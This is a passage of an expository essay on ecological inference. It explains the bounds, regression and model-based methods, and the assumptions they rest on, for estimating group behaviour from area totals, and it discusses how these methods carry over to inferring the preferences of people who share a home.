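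With data on individuals, a researcher could estimate b and c separately, but c would still mix sorting with effects of the place. White voters in county B may have turned to Wallace because of where they lived, or people inclined to support him may already have been living there. Wright's controls make some kinds of sorting less likely. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would want data on the same people before and after they moved.

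The remaining source of error is that results from area data depend on where the boundaries are drawn, which geographers call the *modifiable areal unit problem*. *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, from UCGIS, a consortium for geographic information science, distinguishes two forms of it. Scale matters when small areas fit inside larger ones, as states do inside census divisions, and zoning matters when two maps have the same number of areas but different borders.

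The two villages above can illustrate zoning. Suppose a surveyor redraws the line between North and South, and nobody moves. If the 200 people's houses happened to be in the right spots, the new line alone could change the table from its top row to its bottom row and reverse the correlation between the villages.

Robinson's correlations were stronger when he used larger areas. Grouping states into divisions raised the correlation for race from 0.773 to 0.946 and moved the one for foreign birth from −0.526 to −0.619. Larger areas contain a greater mix of people, so less of the variation lies between them. This makes η_x and η_y smaller in the formula, and dividing by smaller numbers gives a larger r_e. The correlation within areas also rises, which works against this, but Robinson found that the smaller η values usually had the greater effect.

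Boundaries can affect even a simple average. *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (Wong, 2004) gives figures for Washington, D.C., where 69% of residents were non-white. The average share was 72% across census tracts and 56% across the city's 27 zip code areas. An average across areas gives an area with few residents as much weight as one with many, so it describes the typical area and can differ considerably from the share among all residents.

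### When group data are good enough

Sometimes group data are exactly what a researcher wants. To find out whether a state law lowered the state's illiteracy rate, a researcher should measure the state. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* (2014) describes a widespread belief among epidemiologists that associations between individuals are always closer to the truth, and traces it partly to the decades of warnings that followed Robinson. The reanalysis of his census data is a good reason to doubt that belief. But Greenland's point applies here too, because group-level data can be insufficient even for estimating a group-level effect.

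The fallacy isn't inevitable, even for questions about individuals. Kuriwaki and McCartan object that researchers rarely say precisely when it occurs, and they give a condition that rules it out. Each group's average behaviour must be unrelated to the group's local share of the population and to the number of people in the area. In the model above, this means c is zero, so a straight line through the areas has a slope of b, the actual difference between the groups. Coarsening at random (CAR) is a weaker condition that requires the same lack of relationship only among areas with the same observed characteristics.

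The condition also shows that Robinson's comparison of correlations was a little unfair. Suppose that 16.3% of Black people and 2.7% of white people had been illiterate in every state. The states would lie on a straight line, so the correlation across states would be 1, while the correlation among individuals would still be about 0.2. Yet the slope of the line would correctly give the gap between the two groups, 13.6 percentage points. A high correlation between areas therefore doesn't prove a fallacy. The fallacy depends on whether people in the same group behave differently in different places, as native-born Americans did in 1930 and white Southerners did in 1968.

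### Reading a neighbourhood

Suppose a machine finds that city neighbourhoods with more tenants have more paved-over front gardens. It can't safely infer that tenants like paving, because the pattern could have other causes. Tenants may live where rents are low, and rents may be low where the gardens were paved long ago. Or homeowners in crowded areas, which also have more tenants, may pave their gardens to park their cars. The pattern might even disappear if the machine used school districts instead of postcodes. The inference would hold only if tenants treated gardens much the same way everywhere, and homeowners did too.

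A machine with data on only one neighbourhood has less evidence. Unlike an election result, the number of paved gardens isn't a count of residents' choices, so the machine may be wrong to infer from 60 paved gardens out of 100 that the typical resident prefers paving. One landlord who lives elsewhere might own those 60 houses and have paved their gardens to save on upkeep, while the 40 homeowners kept their lawns. In that case every resident, including the landlord's tenants, might prefer grass.

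## Bounds: what group totals establish without further assumptions

The totals for an area limit how its groups could have behaved, though they don't show exactly how each group did behave. Suppose a district has 100 voters, 90 of whom belong to one group, and a candidate gets 50 votes. At most 10 of those votes came from outside the group, so at least 40 came from inside it. This holds whatever the voters' reasons were.

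Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis turned this kind of counting into a general method in 1953, three years after Robinson's paper.

### Deriving the bounds

The method starts from the accounting identity, y = x·p + (1 − x)·q. As before, x is a group's share of the voters and y is the candidate's share of the vote, while p and q are the candidate's support inside and outside the group. Solving for p gives

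p = (y − (1 − x)·q) / x

The analyst knows x and y but not q. However, q is a proportion, so it must lie between 0 and 1. If q is 0, the group cast all of the candidate's votes and p is y/x, its highest possible value. If q is 1, everyone outside the group voted for the candidate and p is (y − (1 − x))/x, its lowest. Either result can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, where no proportion can be, so the formula cuts it off there:

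max(0, (y − (1 − x))/x) ≤ p ≤ min(1, y/x)

For the 10 voters outside the large group, x is 0.1 and y is 0.5. The formula gives bounds of −4 and 5 before the cut-off, so their support could be anything from 0 to 1. For the other 90, x is 0.9, and the same totals limit their support to between 0.44 and 0.56.

This happens to any group that is smaller than both the number of people who voted for the candidate and the number who didn't, because all of its members or none of them could have voted for the candidate. Small groups are usually in this position unless the vote was lopsided.

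The two rates also depend on each other. If all 10 minority voters backed the candidate, 44% of the majority did, and if none of them did, 56% of the majority did. Whatever the totals, both groups could have backed the candidate at the same rate, here 50%, so the totals for a single area can't show that two groups differ.

*Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference* (Tam Cho and Manski, 2008) reproduces Duncan and Davis's example of 409,853 women who had jobs in Chicago in 1940. Of these, 27,601 were nonwhite and 33,674 worked in domestic service. Based on these totals alone, the share of nonwhite women in domestic service could have been anything from 0 to 100%. But 27,601 women can't fill 33,674 jobs, so at least 6,073 white women worked in domestic service. The share among white women was between 1.6% and 8.8%.

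These bounds are *sharp*, meaning that every value inside them fits the data. Narrowing them requires a further assumption or more data.

Bounds require an outcome with known limits. The ranges for the two people sharing a thermostat came from the same reasoning, with 18 and 26 degrees in place of 0 and 1. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026) point out in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* that the method applies only to bounded outcomes, which is a problem for outcomes like exposure to air pollution that have no obvious maximum. The analyst also has to know x. If the groups' shares in the example were unknown, as influence weights usually are in a household, each group's rate could be anything from 0 to 1.

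### Adding up districts

Analysts usually have data from more than one district and want each group's rate across all of them. Suppose two districts have 100 voters each, and everyone belongs to group A or group B.

| | First district | Second district | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share of voters | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Average outcome | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| A's possible rates | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
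| B's possible rates | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The last column averages the district bounds, weighted by the share of the group living in each district. A has 20 members in the first district and 80 in the second, so its lowest possible rate is 0.2·0 + 0.8·0.5 = 0.4 and its highest is 0.2·1 + 0.8·0.75 = 0.8. B's bounds are calculated the same way.

Because the groups are equal in size and the overall rate is 0.45, a rate of 0.8 for A implies 0.1 for B, and 0.4 for A implies 0.5 for B. A's rate minus B's is therefore between −0.1 and 0.7, so A might support the candidate far more than B does, or slightly less.

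That is still better than combining the districts first. With only the combined totals, A's rate could be anything from 0 to 0.9.

The bounds get narrower as the groups become more segregated. If A made up 5% of the first district and 95% of the second, with the same outcomes, A's rate would be between 0.55 and 0.65 and B's between 0.25 and 0.35. The intervals no longer overlap, so A must have the higher rate. If the groups lived entirely apart, each district's outcome would be one group's rate. The bounds are wider when the groups are mixed, and a shared household is about as mixed as an environment can be.

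### Assuming only a direction

An analyst may be unwilling to guess how much two groups differ but fairly sure which has the higher rate. Manski (2018) considered this kind of assumption for a single area in *Credible ecological inference for medical decisions with personalized risk assessment*. Suppose the minority in the district with the 10% minority supports the candidate at least as much as the majority does. Then the minority's rate is between 0.5 and 1, and the majority's is between 0.44 and 0.5.

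*Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to rates across many areas. It uses the directions of two associations. The first is whether A's members have a higher or lower rate than B's members in the same district. The second is whether members of the same group have a higher or lower rate in districts where A is more common.

The model used earlier, yᵢ = a + b·xᵢ + c·x̄_g, shows why the directions help. In it, b is the comparison of neighbours and c is the comparison of places. The slope of the line through the two districts is their sum, b + c = (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5.

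The overall gap between the groups is a different combination of b and c. The average member of A lives in a district where A's share is 0.68, and the average member of B lives in one where it's 0.32. So

gap = b + c·(0.68 − 0.32) = b + 0.36c

If b is 0 and c is 0.5, the gap is 0.18. In that case neighbours behave alike, and A's rate is higher only because more of its members live in the second district. If b is 0.5 and c is 0, the gap is 0.5, the estimate Leo Goodman's regression method would give. If b and c are both positive, the gap is between 0.18 and 0.5. They can't both be negative, because they add up to 0.5.

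An analyst who assumes only that b and c have the same sign can therefore conclude that A's rate is higher by between 0.18 and 0.5. Elzayn and colleagues call this assumption *contextual reinforcement*. They prove that the bounds hold without the linear model, and that the directions need to hold only on average across areas.

| Assumption | A's rate minus B's |
|---|---|
| None | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| b is zero or more | 0.18 to 0.7 |
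| c is zero or more | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| b and c have the same sign | 0.18 to 0.5 |
| b is zero or more, c is zero or less | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| b is zero or less, c is zero or more | −0.1 to 0.18 |

In *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, Jiang, King and colleagues (2018) assume instead that each group's average rate changes linearly with the local mix. The data don't identify the slopes of these lines, but the Duncan–Davis bounds limit them, because a line that is too steep would go outside the bounds. For example, suppose a candidate gets 10% of the vote in every precinct, whatever its racial mix. Where nearly all the voters are white, white support must be about 10%. As the Black share rises from 0 to 1, white support can move by at most 10 percentage points in either direction. On real data sets with known answers that passed the researchers' checks, this method narrowed the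 Duncan–Davis bounds by about 45% on average, and the narrower bounds still contained the true value more than 97% of the time.

### Vaccination and party

Elzayn and colleagues applied their method to COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. For 3,115 counties, they had the share of residents with at least one dose by the end of 2021 and the Republican share of the 2020 presidential vote. Vaccination rates were lower in more Republican counties. The researchers wanted to know how much lower the rate was among Republicans than among everyone else, a group they call Democrats although it includes third-party voters.

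| Assumption | Republican rate minus Democratic rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −77.4 to 52.8 |
| Within a county, Republicans' rate is no higher than Democrats' | −77.4 to −5.5 |
| Each party's rate is no higher in more Republican counties | −47.9 to 52.8 |
| Both associations run the same way | −47.9 to −5.5 |

Without further assumptions, data from more than three thousand counties couldn't show which party had the higher vaccination rate. Assuming contextual reinforcement makes the interval about 67% narrower and puts the rate higher among Democrats (between 61% and 81%) than among Republicans (between 33% and 56%). The gap could still be anywhere from 6 to 48 points, and those two extremes would call for quite different public health campaigns.

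The argument for assuming reinforcement is that individual attitudes shape local conditions. If Republicans are more reluctant to be vaccinated, a county with many Republicans is more likely to elect officials who don't require vaccination, and its residents of both parties are more likely to know people who refuse it. If Democrats had been more reluctant, the same reasoning would apply to counties with many Democrats.

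Elzayn and colleagues also checked the directions of the two associations against data on individuals. They linked voter registration files to electronic health records for about 1.3 million registered Republicans and Democrats in 2,576 counties. Republicans had lower vaccination rates than Democrats in similar counties, and members of both parties had lower rates where Republicans were more common. Both associations therefore had the same sign, as the assumption requires.

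The researchers had 1.3 million individual records but still estimated bounds from county totals, because the people in the records may not be typical of the country. They trusted the records for the directions of the associations but not for their sizes. This caution seems justified, since vaccination rates in the linked records stay below about a third for both parties. The rates in the county data are far higher, presumably because many people got their shots somewhere other than their usual clinic. The shots missing from the records would reverse both directions only if they were very uneven across parties or places, and the results were similar when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the national population.

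The accounting identity requires x and y to describe the same people, but here y covers all residents, including children, while x covers only voters. This mismatch affects even the widest interval. Although the bounds are free of assumptions about behaviour, they do assume that non-voters divide between the parties as voters do.

The method also gives bounds for individual counties under the stronger assumptions that the directions hold locally and that counties with the same party mix have the same average rate for each party. In Contra Costa County, California, the estimated rate is between 50% and 77% for Republicans and between 77% and 87% for Democrats. The intervals meet at 77%, the county's overall rate, because both parties would have that rate if neighbours behaved alike.

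### When the directions differ

The Wallace vote in North Carolina shows what can go wrong. There, b was negative because Black voters rejected Wallace, but c was positive because white support for him rose with the Black share of the local population.

Suppose the two invented counties from that example, where Wallace's total rose from 27% to 36% as the Black share rose from 10% to 40%, have equal numbers of voters. An analyst who assumed contextual reinforcement would conclude that support for Wallace was between 4 and 30 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters. In fact, no Black voters supported him, and 42% of white voters did.

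The Duncan–Davis bounds are much less precise, but they include the true gap. They range from white support being 42 points higher to Black support being 81 points higher. The true gap is at the 42-point end, because Black support was as low as the totals allowed.

The analyst couldn't have detected the mistake from the county totals, because they are consistent with the false conclusion. Contextual reinforcement is a reasonable assumption for behaviour that spreads between neighbours, as vaccination seems to. It is a bad assumption where one group reacts against another, which is hard to rule out for preferences in a shared environment. For example, a household's rule against loud music may be strictest where one resident loves loud music.

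### Are bounds enough?

McCartan and Kuriwaki object that bounds are often too wide in practice, and that the intervals for different groups almost always overlap. This is a serious objection because researchers usually use ecological inference to find out whether groups differ. Tam Cho and Manski concede that tight bounds on every quantity are rare, but they defend bounds partly because researchers who disagree about every further assumption can still agree on them. Wide bounds also show how much of a more precise answer comes from its assumptions rather than from the data.

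Whether bounds are too wide depends on the question. Tam Cho and Manski describe a study of the 1996 US presidential election, in which the Democratic candidate won 379 electoral votes and needed 270. The study examined whether he would still have won with a different mix of ages and ethnic groups in the population, assuming that each group in each state voted as it had in 1996. Nobody knew how each group had voted, so the study calculated bounds. With the population mix of 2004, he would have received between 302 and 477 electoral votes, so he would certainly have won. With the mix forecast for 2020, the range was 51 to 538, so he could have won or lost.

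A similar point applies to the medical decisions Manski studied, in which a clinician chooses a treatment by predicting a patient's outcome. Suppose a treatment is worthwhile whenever the patient's risk of a disease is above 10%. If the bounds on the risk are 15% and 40%, the clinician should treat the patient, and an exact figure wouldn't change the decision. If the bounds are 5% and 40%, the clinician needs either more information or a way to choose without it.

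Tam Cho and Manski recommend starting with the data alone and then adding assumptions one at a time, the most plausible first. Readers can then see what each assumption contributes and stop at the last one they believe. When bounds don't settle a question, it can be tempting to adopt whatever assumption does. Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl warned in 1950 against specifying a model in order to make the quantity of interest identifiable, in a passage that Molinari (2020) quotes in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*.

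## Point estimates from group totals: the methods and what they assume

Many users of ecological inference want a single estimate rather than a range. For example, experts in US Voting Rights Act cases use it to estimate how differently racial groups vote. A single estimate requires stronger assumptions than those that narrow the bounds.

### Goodman's regression

Leo Goodman's method, published in 1953, relies on the assumption that a group behaves alike on average wherever it lives. If group A's rate p and group B's rate q are the same everywhere, the accounting identity describes a straight line:

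y = p·x + q·(1 − x)

Here x is A's share of a district and y is the district's average outcome. The analyst fits this line to all the districts by least squares. The estimate of p is the line's height at x = 1, a hypothetical district where everyone belongs to A, and the estimate of q is its height at x = 0.

The two equal-sized districts used earlier had A shares of 20% and 80% and average outcomes of 0.3 and 0.6. The line through them has a slope of 0.5, so Goodman's estimates are 0.70 for A (at x = 1) and 0.20 for B (at x = 0).

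A line always fits two points, so this fit is no evidence for the assumption. With more districts, it is easy to check the strictest version of the assumption, that the rates are constant. As *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* points out, if they were constant, two districts would determine them and every other district would lie exactly on the same line. Real districts scatter around the line, so analysts instead assume the weaker condition that a group's average rate is unrelated to its local share and to the local population, which rules out the ecological fallacy. Kuriwaki and McCartan call this condition *coarsening completely at random* (CCAR). They also note that Goodman warned against assuming constant rates.

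Few districts consist of a single group, so the ends of the line usually lie beyond the data, and the estimates there can be impossible. If the two outcomes had been 0.1 and 0.7, the estimate for B would have been −0.1. An impossible estimate may mean that the assumption is false, but it can also arise by chance when the assumption is true, especially for a small minority whose share is close to zero in every district.

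### The neighbourhood model

David Freedman and colleagues proposed a very different assumption in 1991. In their neighbourhood model, groups in the same place behave alike, though places can differ as much as they like:

p_g = q_g = y_g

The subscript g stands for the district. A group's overall rate is then the average of the district outcomes, weighted by the share of its members who live in each district. For A this is 0.2·0.3 + 0.8·0.6 = 0.54, and for B it is 0.8·0.3 + 0.2·0.6 = 0.36.

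| Method | A's rate | B's rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman's regression | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Neighbourhood model | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Both sets of estimates come from the same data and reproduce the district totals exactly. Data from more districts wouldn't be evidence against the neighbourhood model either, because it gives each district its own rate and so fits any data.

Elzayn and colleagues prove that the neighbourhood gap always equals Goodman's gap multiplied by the share of the variation in group membership that lies between districts. Here that share is 0.36, so the neighbourhood gap is 0.36 × 0.50 = 0.18. The share is less than 1 whenever some district is mixed, so the neighbourhood model then gives a smaller gap in the same direction. An analyst who runs both methods therefore learns nothing from their agreement on which group has the higher rate.

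The neighbourhood model also depends on where the boundaries are. If it holds in both districts, it fails in the county they make up, because A's rate there is 0.54 and B's is 0.36. The model seems most believable for things that affect a whole place at once, such as air pollution, and least so for votes.

### King's model

In 1997 the political scientist Gary King combined Goodman's regression with the Duncan–Davis bounds. A district's totals restrict its two rates to a line segment. In the first district, for example, 0.2·p + 0.8·q = 0.3. If Goodman's assumption held exactly, the segments for all districts would cross at one point, which for the two districts is p = 0.7 and q = 0.2. Real segments don't all cross at one point, so King's model treats each district's pair of rates as a draw from a single distribution:

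(p_g, q_g) ~ Normal(μ, Σ), truncated so that both rates lie between 0 and 1

This distribution is shaped like a hill over a square, cut off at the square's edges. μ sets where the peak is, and Σ sets how much each rate varies and how closely the two vary together. The method estimates μ and Σ from all the districts, then works out which parts of each district's segment are most probable and averages the results over districts.

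Suppose the average rates are 0.70 for group A and 0.20 for group B, and a third district, split evenly between the groups, has an outcome of 0.55. The averages predict 0.45, which is 0.10 too low. If the two rates vary equally and independently, and truncation makes no difference, both estimates for this district rise by 0.10, to 0.80 and 0.30. If A's rate instead has twice the standard deviation of B's, A's estimate rises by 0.16 and B's by 0.04. Either pair fits the district's total. Data from more districts make the estimated joint distribution of the two rates more accurate, but they never determine the exact rates in this district.

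King's basic model needs the same strong assumption as Goodman's regression, CCAR. It uses the same single-peaked distribution for every district, so A's expected rate is the same in a district that is 90% A as in one that is 10% A. Unlike Goodman's regression, it also specifies the shape of the variation around the average. In return, its estimates always respect the bounds, and they are often more precise when the assumption holds.

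*Iff the Assumption Fits*, by Cho, compared the two methods on simulated data that broke one assumption at a time. Both still did well when the distribution had the wrong shape and when neighboring districts were alike. Both were badly wrong when the groups' rates were related to their shares. In those simulations, King's estimate for one group was on average 25 of its own standard errors from the truth, compared with about 19 for Goodman's. Informative bounds do limit how wrong the model can be, as King argued, but the bounds in Cho's simulated data ruled out very little.

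### Count models

Voters often have more than two options, and analysts often compare more than two groups. King's model is hard to extend to these cases because the truncated normal distribution becomes difficult to compute with. Rosen, Jiang and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference for Ecological Inference*, instead model the number of people who choose each option:

(M₁, …, M_J) ~ Multinomial(N, x₁β₁ + … + x_Kβ_K)

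M₁ to M_J are the counts for the J options in a district of N people. Group k makes up a share x_k of the district, and β_k lists the probabilities that its members choose each option. Each β_k follows a Dirichlet distribution, which produces proportions that add up to 1.

This formula gives everyone in a precinct the same blended probabilities. If 50 white voters all vote Republican and 50 Black voters all vote Democratic, the Democrats are certain to get 50 votes. But the model gives each of the 100 voters a 50% chance of voting Democratic, so the total would typically be about 5 votes above or below 50. Kuriwaki and McCartan object that a method for estimating differences between groups shouldn't assume that everyone in a precinct has the same probabilities. The model also draws each group's probabilities independently, whereas King's model estimates how closely the groups' rates are related.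 Greiner and Quinn's 2009 count model avoids both problems by modelling each group's votes separately and letting the groups' preferences be correlated.

The expected counts in these models are still linear in the group shares. Without covariates, they therefore need CCAR too.

### Comparing only similar places

CCAR is hard to believe in most applications. McCartan and Kuriwaki point out that, for votes by race, it would mean white voters in Seattle have the same preferences as white voters in rural, heavily Republican Fairmount, Georgia.

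Coarsening at random (CAR) is more believable because it compares only places with the same covariates, z:

E[p_g | z, x, N] = E[p_g | z]

The same must hold for q_g. Among districts with the same z, knowing A's share (x) or the district's population (N) must not help predict A's rate. Medical researchers make a similar assumption when they estimate a drug's effect from patients who chose whether to take it. They adjust for age and health, and hope that the patients who took the drug don't differ in any other way from those who didn't.

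Thinking about individuals can make CAR easier to judge. CAR holds if people from the same group have the same expected outcome in all places with the same covariates, although this condition is stronger than CAR requires.

Cho's paper uses a made-up election to show how much a covariate can help. The election has six precincts of 200 voters each, three leaning Democratic and three leaning Republican, and the question is how each group voted on Bill Clinton.

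| Precincts | Minority voters | Majority voters | Minority support | Majority support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning Democratic | 320 | 280 | 70% | 60% |
| Leaning Republican | 230 | 370 | 50% | 30% |
| All six | 550 | 650 | 62% | 43% |

Goodman's regression on all six precincts puts support for Clinton at 90% among minority voters and 20% among majority voters. King's basic model gives 77% and 30%. Both methods exaggerate the difference, because minority voters are more common in the precincts where both groups support Clinton more.

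Fitting a separate line to each kind of precinct recovers the true values. In the Democratic-leaning precincts, the minority's share is 40%, 50% and 70%, and Clinton's vote is 64%, 65% and 67%. The line through these points reaches 70% at x = 1 and 60% at x = 0. The line for the other three precincts reaches 50% and 30%. Weighting these figures by how many members of each group live in each kind of precinct gives (320·0.7 + 230·0.5)/550 = 0.62 for the minority and (280·0.6 + 370·0.3)/650 = 0.43 for the majority.

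This works perfectly because Cho made each group's support constant within each kind of precinct. With real data, the hard part is choosing the covariate. In one of Cho's tests, a researcher could have defended controlling for either income or age, but King's extended model's estimate of the share of college graduates among Black respondents was off by 3 percentage points with income and by 37 with age.

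### Why the regression stays linear in group shares

Covariates can change the line from one kind of district to another, but among districts with the same covariates the relationship with x still has to be a straight line. Averaging the accounting identity over districts with the same z and x gives

E[y | z, x] = x·E[p_g | z, x] + (1 − x)·E[q_g | z, x] = x·f_A(z) + (1 − x)·f_B(z)

where f_A(z) and f_B(z) are the groups' average rates in districts with covariates z. The second step uses CAR, which makes these averages the same for every x.

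The analyst therefore doesn't have to decide whether to square the group share or take its logarithm. The covariates are harder to model, because f_A and f_B can have any shape and a covariate can affect the two groups differently. In Cho's precincts, a Democratic leaning adds 20 points to minority support and 30 to majority support. A regression that added "leaning" as another term would force both groups to shift by the same amount. To avoid this, Kuriwaki and McCartan multiply each covariate by each group's share.

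A curved relationship is evidence against CAR, and McCartan and Kuriwaki propose a test for curvature. They don't recommend relying on it, because it can miss violations and doesn't measure how much bias they cause. For example, in the earlier model with b and c, any c other than zero violates CAR, but the district averages still lie on a straight line, so a test for curvature couldn't detect the violation however much data we had.

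### The debiased estimator

Estimating f_A and f_B flexibly can require many terms. In a study of exposure to air pollution, McCartan and Kuriwaki fitted 5,852 coefficients to data on 31,853 zip code areas. Ordinary least squares would probably overfit with that many, so they used a penalty that shrinks the coefficients towards zero. This makes the estimates more stable but also biases them.

Their debiased estimator corrects for this with a second ingredient, a weight for each district. They choose the weights so that a weighted sum of the district outcomes estimates a group's rate directly. In the two-district example, with no covariates, the weights for A are −1/3 and 4/3:

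−1/3·0.3 + 4/3·0.6 = 0.70

This is Goodman's estimate again. Suppose a penalty had shrunk the regression's estimates to 0.60 for A and 0.30 for B. They would predict outcomes of 0.36 and 0.54, which are 0.06 too high in the first district and 0.06 too low in the second. Applying A's weights to these errors gives a correction:

−1/3·(−0.06) + 4/3·0.06 = 0.10

Adding 0.10 to 0.60 brings the estimate back to 0.70. With covariates, the estimator likewise averages f_A(z) over the places where A's members live, then adds the weighted sum of the prediction errors.

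The result is *doubly robust* because a correct regression has errors that average out to zero even with bad weights, and correct weights fix a bad regression. This only protects against mistakes in modelling the covariates, so it doesn't help if CAR is false. The correction can also push an estimate below 0 or above 1.

McCartan and Kuriwaki compared methods on 1,000 simulated data sets of 500 districts each. They drew the groups' rates from a truncated normal distribution, as in King's model, but made both the rates and the group shares depend on three covariates.

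| Method | Covariates | Typical error, in percentage points | 95% intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman | No | 5.4 | 31% |
| King | No | 5.1 | 22% |
| Rosen and colleagues | No | 6.4 | 86% |
| Goodman | Yes | 1.4 | 86% |
| King | Yes | 1.6 | 74% |
| Rosen and colleagues | Yes | 8.3 | 75% |
| Debiased estimator | Yes | 1.3 | 99% |

Controlling for covariates mattered far more than choosing among Goodman's, King's and the debiased method. The covariates had simple linear effects here, so the debiased estimator's flexibility could add little, and its main advantage was intervals that better reflected the uncertainty. The count model did worse with covariates.

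### Positivity

Covariates are useful only if group shares still vary enough among districts with the same covariates to estimate each group's preferences separately. This condition is called *positivity*.

The estimates are more sensitive to local events when the districts have similar shares of each group. If the two districts had been 45% and 55% A, rather than 20% and 80%, the weights for A would have been −4.5 and 5.5. A local event that raised the second district's outcome by 1 percentage point would then raise the estimate of A's rate by 5.5 points, compared with 1.3 points in the original example. Most places have nearly equal numbers of men and women, so estimates of the gender gap in voting are usually unstable.

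McCartan and Kuriwaki use the average squared weight as a warning sign. Its minimum is 1 when the weights average 1. In the two-district example, it is 3.8 with the original shares and 101 with shares of 45% and 55%. In the air pollution data, it ranged from 26 to 75, depending on the group. They still thought positivity was plausible there because each group's share varied a reasonable amount from place to place, but they expected less precise estimates.

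Adding covariates makes CAR more plausible but can remove the variation that positivity requires. In the Wallace example, Kuriwaki and McCartan consider controlling for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. Among counties with a similar history of slavery, white support for Wallace may well have been unrelated to the Black share of the population. But those counties also had similar Black shares in 1968, so the estimates would rest on little variation and be highly unstable. In the extreme case, if an analyst controlled for the group's share itself, CAR would hold automatically, but the data would contain no information about the difference between the groups.

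### One unusual precinct

Even when group shares vary, most of the variation may come from a few places. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 precincts in which the first group's average rate was 0.508. That group was small in most precincts, so the regression line had to extend well beyond the data. The regression estimate was still close to the true rate, at 0.509, and King's model gave 0.511.

They then added one precinct where the first group made up 90% of the population. In that precinct, everyone in the group had the outcome and nobody else did, so the precinct's average was 0.9. The group's true average rate across all precincts rose only to 0.53, but the regression's estimate was now off by more than 40 percentage points, and King's model did a little better.

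The new precinct had so much influence because it was the only one near the right-hand end of the line. It also violated CCAR, since the group's rate was highest where its share was highest. When Kuriwaki and McCartan added a covariate that distinguished this precinct from the others, the estimate returned to 0.51. This is only partly reassuring, because a covariate that picks out a single precinct has much the same effect as deleting it. An analyst who didn't know the true answer might have trusted that precinct most, because its result comes closest to reflecting the group alone.

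### How wrong could an unobserved factor make the estimate?

Covariates can only adjust for what somebody has measured. *Sensitivity analysis* starts from the possibility that CAR would hold if the analyst could also control for some unobserved factor, U. McCartan and Kuriwaki, extending earlier work on causal inference, prove that leaving out U biases the estimate by a limited amount:

|bias| ≤ ρ · S · C_y · C_x

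The data determine S, which increases with the regression's errors and the district weights. C_y² is the share of the remaining variation in outcomes that U explains, after allowing for the covariates and group shares. C_x increases with the share of the remaining variation in group shares that U explains. The correlation ρ is at most 1, so an analyst can set it to 1 for the worst case.

Because the terms multiply, U causes no bias unless it is related to both the outcomes and the group shares. For example, suppose the regression's typical error is 0.05 and the average squared weight is 25. Then S is 0.05 × √25 = 0.25. If U explains 20% of the remaining variation in both the outcomes and the group shares, C_y is about 0.45 and C_x is about 0.5. The bias is then at most about 0.056, or roughly 6 percentage points.

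Analysts can also calculate how strong U would have to be to remove a finding. In the air pollution study, the estimates suggested that among people earning under $20,000 a year, non-white residents were exposed to about 2 micrograms more fine particles per cubic metre than white residents. To explain away this gap, U would have to exceed only about 3% on at least one of two measures of strength, one for the outcomes and one for the weights.

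To help judge whether such a factor is likely, McCartan and Kuriwaki left out each observed covariate in turn and calculated how strong it was. A hidden factor as strong as education, poverty or population density probably wouldn't have reversed the gap, but one as strong as geographic location could have caused a bias of nearly 40 micrograms. The comparison is useful only if the hidden factor resembles the observed ones, and the data can't guarantee that it does.

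### Which premises carry over to a shared environment

Researchers developed these methods to study votes, illness and pollution. Using them to work out who wanted what from a shared state, such as the state of a kitchen, is an analogy, and it fails in several places.

| Premise | Election precincts | One shared home |
|---|---|---|
| Influence weights | Known, since each ballot counts once | Usually unknown |
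| Rule of interaction | Addition | Perhaps compromise, a veto or whoever acted last |
| Units to compare | Often hundreds | One |
| Target | A group's average | What particular people want |

Even if the other assumptions hold, the estimates depend on each person's influence, which is unknown. If each member of A in the two districts had twice the influence of each member of B, A's effective shares would be 33% and 89% instead of 20% and 80%. Goodman's method would then give 0.66 for A and 0.12 for B. If each member of A had half the influence of each member of B, it would give 0.78 and 0.24. With many districts, unequal influence would also make the outcomes curve when plotted against the groups' population shares. An analyst couldn't tell from the curve alone whether influence was unequal or CAR was false.

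The problem is worse when the outcome is not a sum of individual preferences. If six of ten housemates want a dog and the house decides by majority, the house gets a dog. An observer who treated that outcome as a total would set y = 1, which the accounting identity allows only if all ten wanted a dog. Even the bounds, which require no assumptions about behaviour, would be wrong.

With a single home, Goodman's regression has only one point, which is too few to determine a line. King's model can't estimate a distribution from one pair of rates, and covariates don't help without other homes to compare. The neighbourhood model still gives an answer, which is that everyone in the home is alike. This is close to the one-human model, which treated Alice and Bob's disagreement about a window as one person's indifference.

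A machine with data on thousands of homes could compare them, but it would mostly learn about groups. It couldn't infer what the tenant in this house wants from the fact that tenants want 20 degrees on average. McCartan and Kuriwaki's method gives intervals for individual districts, but these don't shrink to a point as the number of districts grows.

Observing one home over time may be more promising if different people are home on different days. Each day then corresponds to a district. Goodman's assumption becomes that each person wants the same thing on average, whoever else is home. CAR lets wishes depend on observed conditions such as the weather, but who is home must otherwise be unrelated to what they want. This assumption would fail if someone stayed home mainly when ill and wanted more heat on those days. Positivity requires the combinations of people to vary, so if two residents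 always come and go together, even years of records wouldn't separate their wishes.

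## How the methods perform where the true answer is known

Analysts usually turn to ecological inference because nobody has recorded the true answer, so they can't check their estimates. In a few places, however, individual records do contain the answer. A researcher can add them up into precinct totals, give a method only the totals, and compare its estimates with the records. Kuriwaki and McCartan ran two such tests, one on party registration and one on votes.

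### Party registration in North Carolina

North Carolina publishes the race, party registration and precinct of its registered voters. Kuriwaki and McCartan used 5.1 million registrants in 2,465 precincts and estimated each racial group's party registration, which is closely related to how people vote but not the same. Goodman's regression, King's model and the count model of Rosen and colleagues used no covariates. The debiased estimator used each precinct's education, age, income, population density and distance from a large city or research university as covariates.

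| Percentage registered as Democrats | White | Black | Hispanic | Black minus white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 19.5 | 73.8 | 33.2 | 54 |
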